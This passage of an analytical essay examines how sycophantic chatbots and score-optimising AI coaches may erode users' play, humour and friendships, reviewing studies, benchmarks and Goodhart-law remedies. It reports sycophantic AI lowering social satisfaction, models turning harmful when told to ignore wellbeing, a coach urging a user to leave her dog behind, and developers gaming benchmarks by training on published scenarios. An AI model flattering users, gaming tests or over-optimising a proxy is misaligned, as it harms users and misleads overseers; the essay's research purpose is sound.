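In the three-week study *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 participants discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. By the end, those with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with other people. Measuring only social contact would not have detected this change, and a loneliness scale might not have either, because these participants also felt very well understood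 by their chatbot.

Feeling understood by the AI seems to be part of the problem. People who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic AI, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically explained about 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. People may come to find their friends slow and demanding compared with an AI that makes them feel understood immediately.

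In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This seems inconsistent with the drop in willingness to make up. Perhaps flattery makes an apology feel less necessary without changing how people see the other person.

### Apps that keep score between partners

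Relationship trackers raise a different problem from companion chatbots because they involve two human partners. Some use a phone's sensors to estimate how long and loud sex is, some count messages, and some award points for kind acts such as thanking a partner.

In "The Quantified Relationship" (2018), Danaher, Nyholm and Earp examine eight objections to relationship tracking. Critics say that it reduces a relationship to whatever is easy to count, leads partners to trade favors instead of giving them freely, and replaces trust with monitoring. Danaher and his coauthors take these worries seriously but conclude that tracking can support a good relationship. They recommend cautious openness and more research into helpful uses.

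Much depends on whether scoring an act changes what it means to the people involved. Suppose a husband's app gives him five points for thanking his wife. If she knows about the points, she can no longer be sure why he thanked her, and his thanks may not make her feel any closer to him. But a man who feels grateful and forgets to say so might only need a reminder, which the app could give without keeping score.

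Other uses are easier to defend. A couple who argue about housework could log it for two weeks, discover that one of them does most of it, agree on a fairer split and delete the app. They would be using the number to answer a question they both had. Counting how often they have sex is riskier, because one partner could turn the count into a quota and the other might then agree to sex just to meet it, in which case the count would rise while their intimacy got worse.

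Tracking a relationship also needs the consent of both partners, because one partner can't log it without recording the other. A log of one's own steps, by comparison, reveals little about anyone else.

### What users report

In MIT Media Lab's survey of 1,025 Americans, *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 67 percent said AI had a positive overall influence on their personal lives, and about 4 percent said it had a negative one.

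This is evidence against the idea that AI is causing widespread harm that people can feel. People also know best whether they enjoy something or find it comforting. But "personal life" includes recipes, travel plans and help with a tax return, so someone could answer positively without thinking about their friendships.

To answer the question, people also have to compare their lives with ones they haven't lived. A woman who knows that a chatbot calmed her down on Tuesday can't know whether she would otherwise have called her sister, or whether the call would have led to a weekend visit. Her sister might have noticed the missing calls but wasn't asked. Even after two weeks without AI, 42 percent of the written answers in Zhao and colleagues' trial described little or no change in social life, although the group as a whole was seeing people more often.

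### When the alternative is nobody

For someone who is housebound, or awake at three in the morning with nobody to call, the relevant comparison is with being alone, because a chatbot can't replace company that wasn't available. De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment included that comparison. People who sat and did nothing became lonelier, while people who talked to the chatbot became less lonely.

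People can benefit from talking to an AI even when they would rather talk to a person. In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, people described a recent emotional experience in a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or a stranger. Those who had asked for a person but got the AI rated the conversation about as highly as people who talked to a stranger did, and were somewhat more satisfied.

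The evidence from isolated or very lonely people is encouraging but less rigorous. In a New York pilot program, nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, according to Fortune (2026). Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, told the magazine that a chatbot can't replace the richness of human relationships, "but it's not nothing". Hedrih (2025) describes a Chinese study of severely lonely students who used Replika for up to five months. Their loneliness fell more than that of students who received standard psychological support. They also became less socially anxious and more confident with people, as we would expect if talking to a chatbot is practice for talking to people, though this doesn't show that they made friends.

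A first-semester student and a housebound widow could have the same loneliness score and benefit equally from a chatbot, but the student could lose far more by using it. The widow may be giving up an hour of television. The student is surrounded by people who are also looking for friends, and if she spends her evenings with a chatbot, she may miss the months when friendships are easiest to form.

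Isolation can sometimes be reduced, however. The students who became less lonely by texting needed only a phone and another student, and a charity or a city could pair up housebound people in much the same way. If officials compare a chatbot only with doing nothing, they may buy the chatbot and never try pairing people up. They could also pay for both, so that the widow can talk to the chatbot at three in the morning and to a person in the afternoon.

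## How an evaluation could detect the erosion

To detect an erosion of play, humor or intimacy, an evaluation would have to show that one of them declined, that the AI system caused the decline, and that the decline grows as the system optimizes wellbeing metrics more strongly. Nobody counted jokes in the bank's call centers, and none of the companion chatbot trials questioned the participants' friends.

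Evidence often supports one of these claims without the others. Friends' posts take up a smaller share of people's time on Instagram, but some of those friends now talk in group chats, so the friendships may be fine. Character.AI users who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people, but that may have been true before they started using the site. Etkin's page counter reduced enjoyment, but it only displayed a number and did not optimize anything.

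Erosion may not increase linearly with optimization pressure either. In the four-good example, the coach did not reduce play until it had used up the spare budget, but by the end it had eliminated play entirely. A study that compared no optimization with mild optimization would have shown only benefits.

### Questionnaires about playfulness, humor and closeness

Playfulness is easier to measure than play. The OLIW questionnaire has 28 statements about using play to cheer people up, taking life lightly, playing with ideas and enjoying odd things. *Playful Minds Under Pressure?* reports that scores are fairly stable, with correlations of at least 0.74 between answers a month apart and 0.67 over three months.

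That stability is partly a drawback here, because the questionnaire measures personality and the concern is a change in behavior. Someone who agrees that she has a reputation for being "somewhat unusual or flamboyant" will probably still agree after an app has talked her out of her weekly card game.

The Humor Styles Questionnaire, the most widely used humor questionnaire, has a different problem, which Ruch and Heintz (2017) exposed in *Experimentally Manipulating Items Informs on the (Limited) Construct and Criterion Validity*. The questionnaire has 32 statements about four ways of using humor. Ruch and Heintz wrote one version that kept only the humor and another that removed it, then gave all three versions to 187 people. In the version without humor, for example, a statement about letting people laugh at you too much became one about letting people offend you too much.

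| Humor style | Correlation of original with humor-only version | Correlation of original with humor-free version |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliative (joking with friends) | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Self-enhancing (cheering oneself up) | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Aggressive (teasing, mocking) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-defeating (letting others laugh at you) | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The self-defeating scale had more in common with its humor-free version than with its humor-only version. If an app lowered scores on the scale, people might be joking less at their own expense, or they might feel more respected. In a second sample of 261 people, the links between the four styles and wellbeing disappeared once the researchers controlled for the non-humor wording.

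The affiliative scale comes closest to measuring everyday joking, but people don't see their own humor quite as others do. *Birds of a Feather Laugh Together* reports that the questionnaire's developers found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.33 between self-reports and reports from people who knew the participants. An evaluation might do better to simply ask people how often they laughed with someone else yesterday.

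The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale is a well-tested measure of intimacy that takes less than a minute. It shows seven pairs of circles, from separate to almost completely overlapping, and people choose the pair that best describes their relationship with a particular person. *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2015) tested the scale on 772 adults and found a correlation of 0.85 with an index of closeness built from other scales. *Introducing IOS11 as an extended interactive version* (Baader, Starmer and colleagues, 2024) tested a version with 11 steps on 751 people, which might pick up smaller changes.

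These comparisons show that the circles can distinguish a close relationship from a distant one, but they don't prove that the circles would detect a friendship cooling over a year. An evaluation should also have people rate the same named friend each time. If they rate whoever is closest to them at the moment, a friend they have lost drops out of the data. Each rating gives only one person's view, so the researchers should ask the friend too.

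### Diaries, random prompts and recordings

In the American Time Use Survey, interviewers ask people what they did the previous day, and where they were and who was with them for each activity. Such a diary would show an evening of cards and who came, but not why people played or whether anyone laughed. An evaluation could also ask why people did each activity, which is how Reimer would identify play.

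Researchers can also send prompts to people's phones at random moments and ask what they are doing and why. This relies less on memory than a diary, but each prompt interrupts the activity it is meant to measure. Catching play also takes many prompts. If someone plays for one hour in a 16-hour day, 35 prompts will reach her during play about twice. That is too few to estimate how much she plays, though an average over thousands of people could still be precise.

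Laughter is easier for an outsider to observe. Manson and Robbins (2017), in *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, had 96 students each wear an iPod for three days. It recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, except between midnight and 6 a.m., and research assistants coded what they heard. Earlier work with this method found that coders agree well on things like talking and laughing.

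Recordings can also contradict what people report about themselves. *Ways of Knowing Compassion* describes a study in which people's self-rated mindfulness was unrelated to the prosocial behavior in their recordings.

Recording also intrudes on the privacy of people who never joined the study. California law requires everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording, so the students wore a large button warning that the conversation might be recorded. They could delete any clip before a researcher heard it. They rated the recorder's effect on their behavior at only 1.4 out of 5, and fewer than 2 percent of the recorded conversations mentioned the study. *Cross-species conversations* reports that wearers stop noticing the recorder within about two hours.

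This is more reassuring about the wearers than about their friends, because a wearer can't report a joke that a friend decided not to tell after reading the button. By their own ratings, the volunteers were also more conscientious and less emotional than other students at the university.

Three days of clips from 3,140 people would come to about 6,800 hours of audio, so a large study would need software to find the laughter. The software's errors matter a lot when laughter is rare. As an invented example, suppose 5 percent of clips contain laughter, and the software detects 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the rest. About half of the flagged clips would then contain no laughter. If the share of clips with laughter fell by one fifth, from 5 percent to 4, the number of flagged clips would drop by only 9 percent. A phone could do the detection itself and store only a count, but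 its microphone would still pick up everyone in the room.

| Instrument | Best suited to | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playfulness questionnaire | Lasting changes in how playful people are | How much they play | Low |
| Affiliative humor scale | Joking with friends | Whether anyone laughed | Low |
| Overlapping circles | Closeness to one named person | The other person's view | Identifies a friend |
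| Time diary | Hours with friends or on games | Laughter | Reveals a whole day and the people in it |
| Random prompts | Things people do for their own sake | Brief moments between prompts | Reveals activity and company, and interrupts both |
| Sampled audio | Laughter and conversation | Why people laughed | Records bystanders |

For a large study, diaries and circles look like the best value. A small, paid subgroup could also wear recorders, which would show whether people who report less laughter really laugh less.

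### A trial of a sleep coach

Suppose a company wants to know whether its sleep coach is leading people to give up late evenings with friends. It should first publish its holdout measures, which are outcomes it will record for the evaluation and never use to train, tune or reward the coach. These might be hours spent with friends, closeness to a friend each participant names at the start, and how often people laughed with someone yesterday. Publishing the list prevents anyone from later choosing whichever measure looks best. Every participant then answers questions on these measures once before the trial begins.

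The company next randomly assigns people to four groups, all with the same app. One group gets a fixed version of the coach that never adapts to their sleep scores. In the other three, the coach keeps adapting to raise those scores, with one, four or sixteen rounds of tuning a month. The fixed version should be one that the company never tuned to sleep scores. If the company froze a coach that it had already tuned for years, both sides of the comparison would contain the same harm, and the company would not detect it.

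The app looks the same to everyone, so participants don't need to know which version they have, unlike those in the trial of two weeks without AI. A fifth group with no app would show the effect of tracking alone.

Friends should have the same version of the coach. If one member of a card group goes to bed at ten on the coach's advice, the others lose their game even if they have the fixed version. The company would have to assign whole groups of friends or whole workplace teams to one version, which makes the trial larger.

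Six months is a reasonable minimum for the trial, and the researchers need to keep surveying people who delete the app. Otherwise the trial would leave out anyone who had quit, as the survey of keen cyclists did. The company could then switch everyone to the fixed version for two more months and see whether the late evenings come back. That would strengthen the case that the coach caused the loss. If the evenings don't come back, her friends may have stopped inviting her.

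### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually want a study to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that really exists, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For a comparison of two equal groups, the required number is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group.

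If the hours people spend with friends each week have a standard deviation of five, even an effect of 0.1 standard deviations amounts to half an hour a week, or roughly one evening of cards a month.

Teams make the trial larger because people on the same team resemble one another, so each additional teammate adds less information. The multiplier is:

1 + (team size − 1) × correlation within teams

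With teams of 10 and a within-team correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the required sample to about 2,980 people per group, or 298 teams.

| Situation | People per group |
|---|---|
| Effect of 0.2 | 390 |
| Effect of 0.1 | 1,570 |
| Effect of 0.05 | 6,280 |
| Effect of 0.1, teams of 10 with a correlation of 0.1 | 2,980 |
| Effect of 0.1, three main outcomes with a stricter threshold for each | 2,090 |
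| Effect of 0.1, questionnaire with a reliability of 0.49 | 3,200 |
| Effect of 0.1, adjusting for a first survey that correlates 0.67 with the last | 870 |

The last two rows use real figures. *Adult playful individuals have more long- and short-term relationships* reports a reliability of 0.49 for the statements about playing with ideas in a Portuguese translation of the OLIW. A questionnaire this unreliable can double the size of a trial. The correlation of 0.67 is between OLIW scores taken three months apart, and it shows how much smaller a trial can be with one survey at the start.

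Few existing trials come near these numbers. The trial of the Bloom exercise coach had 54 people, which gave it 80 percent power only for effects of about 0.76 standard deviations or larger. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge averaged about 1,560 people in each of its six groups, so a trial of the right size is possible even without a company's help.

### Why short product tests miss slow losses

Companies run randomized tests, often with millions of users, but many last only a week or two. If a coach steadily reduces time with friends by 0.1 standard deviations over six months, the reduction after two weeks is less than 0.008 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 265,000 people per group. A large platform has enough users, but it would have to ask every participant how much time they spend with friends.

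Companies also tend to test one change at a time. Suppose a company makes 50 changes in a year and each one lowers play by 0.002 standard deviations. An ordinary test wouldn't detect any of them, since detecting a change that small would take nearly four million people per group. Together the changes lower play by 0.1 standard deviations, which a trial with 1,570 people per group could detect, provided one group went the whole year without any of the changes.

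Ratings right after a conversation are even quicker to collect. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, a proposal for a public scoreboard, amandango accepts this tradeoff, calling data over many years ideal but hard to get. Such ratings could detect a chatbot that leaves people upset, but they can't detect one that leaves people content every evening while their friends gradually stop calling.

### Declines that started earlier

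National statistics can't replace the trial because they don't separate the possible causes of a change. Kannan and Veazie (2023) found in the American Time Use Survey that Americans' time with friends fell from about an hour a day in 2003 to about 20 minutes in 2020. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so chatbots can't have caused that fall. Ranked feeds are harder to rule out because they spread during the same years, and the pandemic explains part of the 2020 figure.

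If a decline was already under way, a new system can be wrongly blamed for it. Suppose daily time with friends was falling by two minutes each year before a coach was introduced. We would expect it to fall another four minutes over the next two years even without the coach. Trends can also make a system look better than it is. In the trial of the Flourish app, loneliness also fell among students on the waiting list, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the app with changes that happened over the semester anyway.

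A randomized trial avoids the problem because the older trend affects every group equally. If nobody can randomize, the next best option is to study a system that reaches different cities at different times. Researchers can check whether time with friends changed more in the early cities than in those still waiting. This works only if time with friends would otherwise have changed at a similar rate in both groups, so researchers need several years of earlier data to check whether it had been.

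### What the Flourishing AI Benchmark scores

A six-month trial is slow when companies release new models every few weeks. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions for scoring models, takes hours to run. It can show what advice people would get, but not what happens to them.

The most ambitious attempt to score models on human wellbeing is the Flourishing AI Benchmark, described in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025). They built it for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organizations. Its 1,229 questions cover seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. No dimension is named for play or humor. Intimacy belongs under relationships, which has about 90 questions, roughly half of them from sociology tests and a practice exam for family therapists.

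More than three quarters of the questions have a correct answer. For the rest, the model writes advice, and other language models grade it with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response is actionable. Graders for the other dimensions also score any answer they consider relevant, so financial advice that mentions talking to one's family can earn points for relationships. Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three parts, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

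A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score pulls down the overall score. Hilliard and colleagues chose it to stop models from making up for a weak dimension with a strong one. The mean protects only the dimensions on the list, so a model could advise against every game and joke without directly losing a point.

"Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing" sets 90 out of 100 as the threshold for good alignment, which it calls "somewhat arbitrary". None of the 28 models reached 90 in every dimension, and the best overall score was 72, for OpenAI's o3. On written advice about relationships, o3 scored 89 and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B scored 83, even though Llama got only 27 percent of the exam-style relationship questions right. Llama's high score could mean that small models give excellent advice about friendship, or that the graders reward a caring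 tone.

By 2026 the scores had risen sharply, but much of the rise came from changes to the benchmark. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) cut the set to 807 questions, most of them now open-ended. The best score in tests from December 2025 was 85, but o3 had risen from 72 to 84 even though it was the same model as before.

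Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (June 2026) covered 36 models. The best scored 83 to 84 overall, so again none reached 90 in every dimension. The average score for relationships was 84. Of five models tested in both December and June, three kept the same score and two fell by four points. Gloo couldn't fully explain some of the shifts and noted that the models it uses as graders may change without its knowledge. When scores move by several points for unknown reasons, a slow erosion would be hard to detect.

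Skytland and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't measure what happens to users. A high relationships score therefore means that a model's advice sounds good for relationships. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model's users have closer friendships.

### HumaneBench and ImpactBench

HumaneBench comes closer to testing what happens under pressure. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that researchers gave 15 models 800 scenarios and scored them on eight principles, including respect for people's attention and healthy relationships. They tested the models under their ordinary settings, with instructions to follow the principles, and with instructions to disregard them.

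All 15 models tested behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. When told to disregard people's wellbeing, two thirds became actively harmful and only four stayed prosocial, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*. A model's advice can therefore change greatly with the goal in its instructions, which matters for an AI coach whose company has told it to raise a wellbeing score. However, none of the test's eight principles mentions play or humor, and an instruction to ignore human wellbeing is much cruder than one to improve someone's sleep.

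HumaneBench gives each model a single message to answer. Its founder, Erika Anderson, concedes in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that people build long relationships with chatbots and that benchmarks don't show actual human impact.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a newer project that scored 48,540 whole simulated conversations with ten models on more than 800 behaviors in 14 areas. The areas include creativity and social relationships, but none is devoted to play or humor. Some failures appeared only gradually. One model first gave a balanced way to think about a job offer, but when the simulated user pressed for an answer, it told the user to turn the offer down. MIT Media Lab calls its scores behavioral proxies because a model can pass a test of supporting people's independence without making anyone more independent.

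### A proposed test with paired scenarios

A more direct test could build on the case of the user whose fitness coach suggested that she ditch her dog. Nobody appears to have run such a test.

In the plain version, a user writes that she walks for 40 minutes every morning and wants to raise her pace. In the paired version, she adds that she walks with her dog, who likes to stop and sniff. Everything else stays the same. The score is the difference between two rates:

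drop score = share of paired answers that advise leaving the dog behind − share of plain answers that advise walking alone

If 30 percent of the paired answers advise leaving the dog at home and 5 percent of the plain answers advise walking alone anyway, the drop score is the difference, 25 points. A third version could replace the dog with a heavy bag that she has no reason to carry. A good coach would tell her to leave the bag at home but keep the dog, because the dog is part of why she walks.

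One dog-walking scenario isn't enough, so the test needs perhaps a hundred pairs, such as a bedtime that conflicts with a card night, a productivity goal that conflicts with a long lunch among coworkers, or a screen-time limit that conflicts with a silly group chat. Human raters should read a sample of the answers to check any scoring software, and they would need a rule for compromises. A suggestion to walk the dog and then do a fast lap alone preserves the time with the dog, while a suggestion to cut the walk to ten minutes reduces it and should have its own category.

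The test could vary optimization pressure through the instructions. In one set of runs, the model would be told only to be helpful. In a second, it would be told to raise the user's pace, and in a third, that the company will judge it only on pace. If the drop score rose from each set to the next, the test would provide the same kind of evidence about advice that the sleep coach trial would provide about people. Some runs should also continue for several turns after the user mentions the dog, since the real coach said it understood but later raised the idea again.

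A model that never advised anyone to give anything up would get a perfect drop score but be a bad coach. The test therefore also needs cases where the user should stop, such as cigarette breaks with a friend or a "fun" running habit that hides an eating disorder. The second kind is difficult for models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots missed subtle signs of eating disorders. The test included signs that users presented as fitness or health optimization.

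Even a high drop score would show only that a model gives bad advice. Users may ignore it and take the dog anyway, so a company would still need the trial to learn whether the advice had changed anyone's walks.

### When the detector becomes a target

A company that trained its coach on these scenarios could bring the drop score to zero, but the coach might have learned only to say something nice about dogs, rather than to respect what people enjoy. HumaneBench is open source, and ImpactBench publishes its scenarios and transcripts, so outsiders can check the results, but developers can also train on that material. One safeguard is to write new scenarios for every round of testing, since a model that does well on the old ones and badly on the new ones has learned only how to answer the old ones.

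Measures of people can fail in the same way. If a company rewarded its sleep coach for reported laughter, the coach could send everyone a joke at bedtime. Reported laughter would rise, but people could still be spending fewer late evenings with friends.

### What would count against erosion

A trial can find no significant difference and still miss a real loss. Even if a trial as small as Bloom's found no difference at all, its margin of error would leave room for a loss of half a standard deviation. With 1,570 people per group, the margin is about 0.07 standard deviations. If the most heavily optimized group ended the six months level with the fixed group on hours with friends, laughter and closeness, the trial would rule out an average loss of 0.1 standard deviations on each. That would be good evidence that this coach, at these strengths, wasn't eroding them.

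Other results would also count against erosion. If time with friends fell equally in all four groups, the optimization didn't cause the decline. If time with friends rose with the amount of tuning, better sleep was probably giving people more energy to see them.

A real decline that nobody minded would be the hardest result to interpret. People might have given up a dull weekly card game for something they like better, or, like John and Shelley on their vacation, they might have stopped noticing what they were losing by focusing on the number. The researchers could ask them and the other players whether they miss the game.

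## Ways to protect what is not measured

The simplest way to protect play would be to set a minimum amount. An AI health coach could raise a user's sleep score as much as possible, as long as she still played for six hours a week. But the coach can enforce that rule only if it can measure how much she plays, and no measure of play is both reliable and easy to collect. The remedies below differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

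### Adding play to the score

In the four-good example, a coach that could measure play and intimacy, and counted them equally with steps and sleep, would stop at 5 units of each, for the best possible total of 20. A real coach would have to count something that usually accompanies play, such as hours at social events, and that count would become a target.

Compulsory fun at work shows the danger. Suppose a company wants its staff to play more and rates managers on attendance at a game night. A manager can raise attendance by finding better games or by letting people see that he notices who is missing. An employee who stays for two hours because her absence would be noticed adds two hours to the company's count of play. She would say she is there because her boss expects it, so on Reimer's account she isn't playing, and she has lost an evening with the people she does play with.

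Cubik Partners, a French consultancy, dismissed an employee partly because he refused to join in its "fun" culture, which included end-of-week drinks. France's Court of Cassation ruled in November 2022 that freedom of expression protected his refusal.

Many people enjoy office parties, but problems start when attendance counts toward someone's rating. A company can avoid this by keeping play as a holdout measure, which it tracks but does not optimize. The measure would reveal a loss of play but would not by itself prevent one.

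### Time and space that nobody tracks

A designer who can't measure play can still protect the conditions it needs, such as untracked time. The designer can easily check that a tracker recorded nothing on Saturday evening without knowing whether the user played cards or slept.

In the four-good example, 6 units each of play and intimacy use 72 of the 100 units of budget. If the designer puts those 72 units off limits, the coach has only the other 28 for steps and sleep, however the user spends the protected 72. The workplace equivalents are time that no software assigns and rooms where nothing records the conversation. Managers provided privacy on the curtained production lines and time in the call center's shared breaks, and let people use them as they liked.

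Protected time helps friendships only if friends have it together. Suppose four friends each have three protected evenings a week. If each friend's evenings fall at random, the chance that all four are free on a given evening is (3/7)⁴, or about 3 percent, so they can meet roughly once a month. If they all have the same three evenings, they can meet three times a week.

The protection also has to last until the next morning. A late Saturday night lowers Sunday's sleep score unless the coach excludes that night too, and a user who knows this may go home early. Missing data shouldn't break a streak or lower a weekly average. The software also shouldn't infer what happened, as Google's coach apparently did when it treated a day without the device as full recovery.

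However, people may not use an untracked hour for play. Protecting the hour keeps out only the systems designed to respect it. If a sleep coach leaves Saturday evening alone, a video feed may still fill it, or the user may fill it with small tasks, as the employees with AI tools did at lunch.

### Stopping early

Another approach is to keep the score the same but limit how hard the system optimizes it. According to Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law, some proxy and some limit will work, but designers still have to find them.

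Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule. They treat the score and the real goal as two arrows, each pointing in the direction that would improve it fastest, and call the angle between them θ. The system should stop when:

gain in score / size of the change in behavior < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain

The steepest possible gain is the most that a change of size one could add to the score. The system should stop when it has to make a large change for a small gain in the score.

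The same geometry applies to the four-good example. The score covers two of four equally valuable goods, so θ is 45 degrees. Change in the table is the straight-line distance between states, counting all four goods. The steepest possible gain is 1.41 per unit of change, so the coach should stop when its gain falls below 1 per unit.

| Stretch of the coach's route | Gain in score | Size of the change | Gain per unit of change |
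|---|---|---|---|
| Using up the spare budget | 3.48 | 2.46 | 1.41 |
| From there to the peak | 2.52 | 2.27 | 1.11 |
| From the peak back to the starting utility | 4.00 | 6.32 | 0.63 |
| From there to the end | 0.14 | 1.42 | 0.10 |

The gain per unit of change reaches 1 exactly at the peak, so the rule works perfectly here. But a company that can't measure play can't apply the rule exactly, because the size of the change includes changes in play and intimacy, and calculating θ requires knowing how much the score leaves out. The company could still use a rough version, in which a coach doesn't rearrange someone's whole week to gain one more point of sleep score.

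Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. With it, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule is cautious by design, because it stops as soon as continuing might set back any possible true goal within the angle θ. If the designers underestimate θ, the true reward may still fall.

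Measuring the real goal on a small sample may be enough to find a good point to stop optimizing a metric. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that write several answers and pick the one with the highest score. Writing more answers increases the optimization pressure. The paper proves that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality changes direction at most once as pressure increases. Its tuning method uses both scores and true ratings to find that turning point.

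A company could therefore have people rate a few hundred jokes and use the ratings to decide how many candidates a chatbot should write before picking one. That is far cheaper than measuring humor for every user every day. (The ratings would no longer be a holdout measure, so the company would need other ones to check the result.)

The right point to stop optimizing may move when the model or its users change. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance when optimizing a general-purpose AI's goal will start to do harm, and concludes that such systems need a limit on optimization as a matter of principle.

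### Choosing at random among good options

A system can also optimize less aggressively by sometimes passing over the top-scoring option. Khalaf and colleagues tested this in language models by making each option's probability proportional to exp(λ × score), and found that it reduced the damage from flawed scores. Suppose a strict bedtime plan scores 0.9 and a plan that allows a card night scores 0.8. The system picks the plan with the card night about 1 percent of the time when λ is 50, and 38 percent of the time when λ is 5.

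Quantilization is a related method that guarantees a limit on expected harm. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the idea, from MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer starts with a trusted collection of actions, such as things a person might ordinarily do. The system ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top tenth. Taylor shows that the expected harm is at most 10 times that of picking at random from the whole collection, or at most 100 times if the system picks from the top hundredth.

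This works well against rare disasters. If one ordinary week in a thousand includes something drastic, such as cutting off all one's friends, at most one chosen week in a hundred will.

But a week without friends isn't rare. Suppose people spend no time with friends in 30 percent of ordinary weeks, and sleep best in those weeks. Every week in the top tenth could then be friendless. The guarantee wouldn't prevent this, because its limit of 10 times 30 percent is more than 100 percent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) similarly finds that picking at random among high-scoring states works when few states have misleading scores.

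Repetition makes this worse, because one quiet week is ordinary but 52 in a row are not. MIRI notes that standard quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A coach that chose among plans for a whole year might do better, since few people spend a year without friends.

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where the trusted collection would come from. If a company used its customers' weeks from last year, after years of coaching, the collection might already contain too few card nights. The essay also warns that choosing from an ever smaller top fraction can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

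### Holding play steady and revising the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for the losses in their model. The first is to require the system to leave every unmentioned good at its current level. If the coach holds play and intimacy at 6 each, it can raise steps and sleep only to 3.74 each. The total is 19.5, compared with 14.1 without protection, and any increase in the score now increases the total too.

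To obey this rule, the coach needs a complete list of what to leave alone, the current level of each item, and a forecast of how its advice would change those levels. It doesn't need to know how valuable each item is. Even so, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the rule to be hard to implement robustly, because the list of things people care about is long and partly unknown. The rule also preserves bad situations, so someone who begins with no play and no intimacy gets no benefit from it.

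Their second remedy lets a person change the goal as she sees the results. At each review, the goal should contain the goods that would then add the most value to her for the budget they use. At the start of the example, a little more sleep adds three times as much value as a little more play for the same budget, so she is right to ask for sleep. When all four goods reach 5, a little more of any of them adds the same value, so she should tell the coach to stop, which gives her the full 20.

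She can do this without a scale for measuring play. She only has to judge whether she would now prefer another hour of sleep or another hour of cards, and most people can probably do that if they stop to think.

The method works only if the coach changes her life no faster than she can react. Suppose the coach adds one unit each of steps and sleep every month after the peak. If she reviews the goal a month late, her total will have fallen from 20 to 19.5, and after two months it will be back to 16, where it started.

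The guarantee also assumes the coach never wastes anything, so it reduces play only when that makes room for more steps or sleep. Without that assumption, the only safe policy in the model is to switch the system off at once. The user must also remain free to change the goal, which an app could undermine by hiding the setting or warning her about a lost streak.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model. At each review, the goal contains the goods that currently matter most and least, and the system holds the rest steady. But the goal would sometimes include play, so the coach would again need a way to measure it.

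### Goals that users write

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Their affiliations include Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they state that the views are their own. They argue that users and communities should decide what flourishing means, and that a competitive market could offer different sets of values for the same underlying model. A card club, for example, might choose a set under which the AI never comments on bedtimes.

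The paper warns that its own program "risks morphing into paternalism" if designers hide their values in a system and call the result benevolent. It contrasts guidance a user has authorized with goals someone else defines or enforces for her. It also warns that optimizing a single proxy for wellbeing, such as happiness, may distort the flourishing it is meant to serve.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an AI could use its memory to give long-term projects priority over impulsive requests. Play is a hard case for this approach because much of it begins as an impulsive request. A woman who wrote "sleep more" in January may want to stay up with a visiting friend in March, and an AI coach that held her to the January goal would be wrong about what she wants. A simple safeguard is to let her suspend a goal for a night without giving a reason. The paper leaves open when an AI may resist what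 a user says she wants.

Users can also set bad goals. John and Shelley, who skipped dinners on vacation to meet their step targets, might well have asked a coach for more steps. If most users keep the default settings, the company still sets most of the goals.

Some evidence suggests that public input can shape a model. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which about 1,000 people helped draft principles for an Anthropic model. The model showed less social bias and performed equally well on benchmarks. The project didn't test whether the model's users led better lives.

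### Scoring AI by its return on flourishing

An August 2026 proposal relies much more on measurement. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, would judge an AI system by how much it improves people's lives for the resources it uses:

return on flourishing = change in flourishing / resources invested

One proposal defines flourishing as a weighted sum of six kinds of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. It would add this sum to the goal that an AI system pursues, alongside profit or output.

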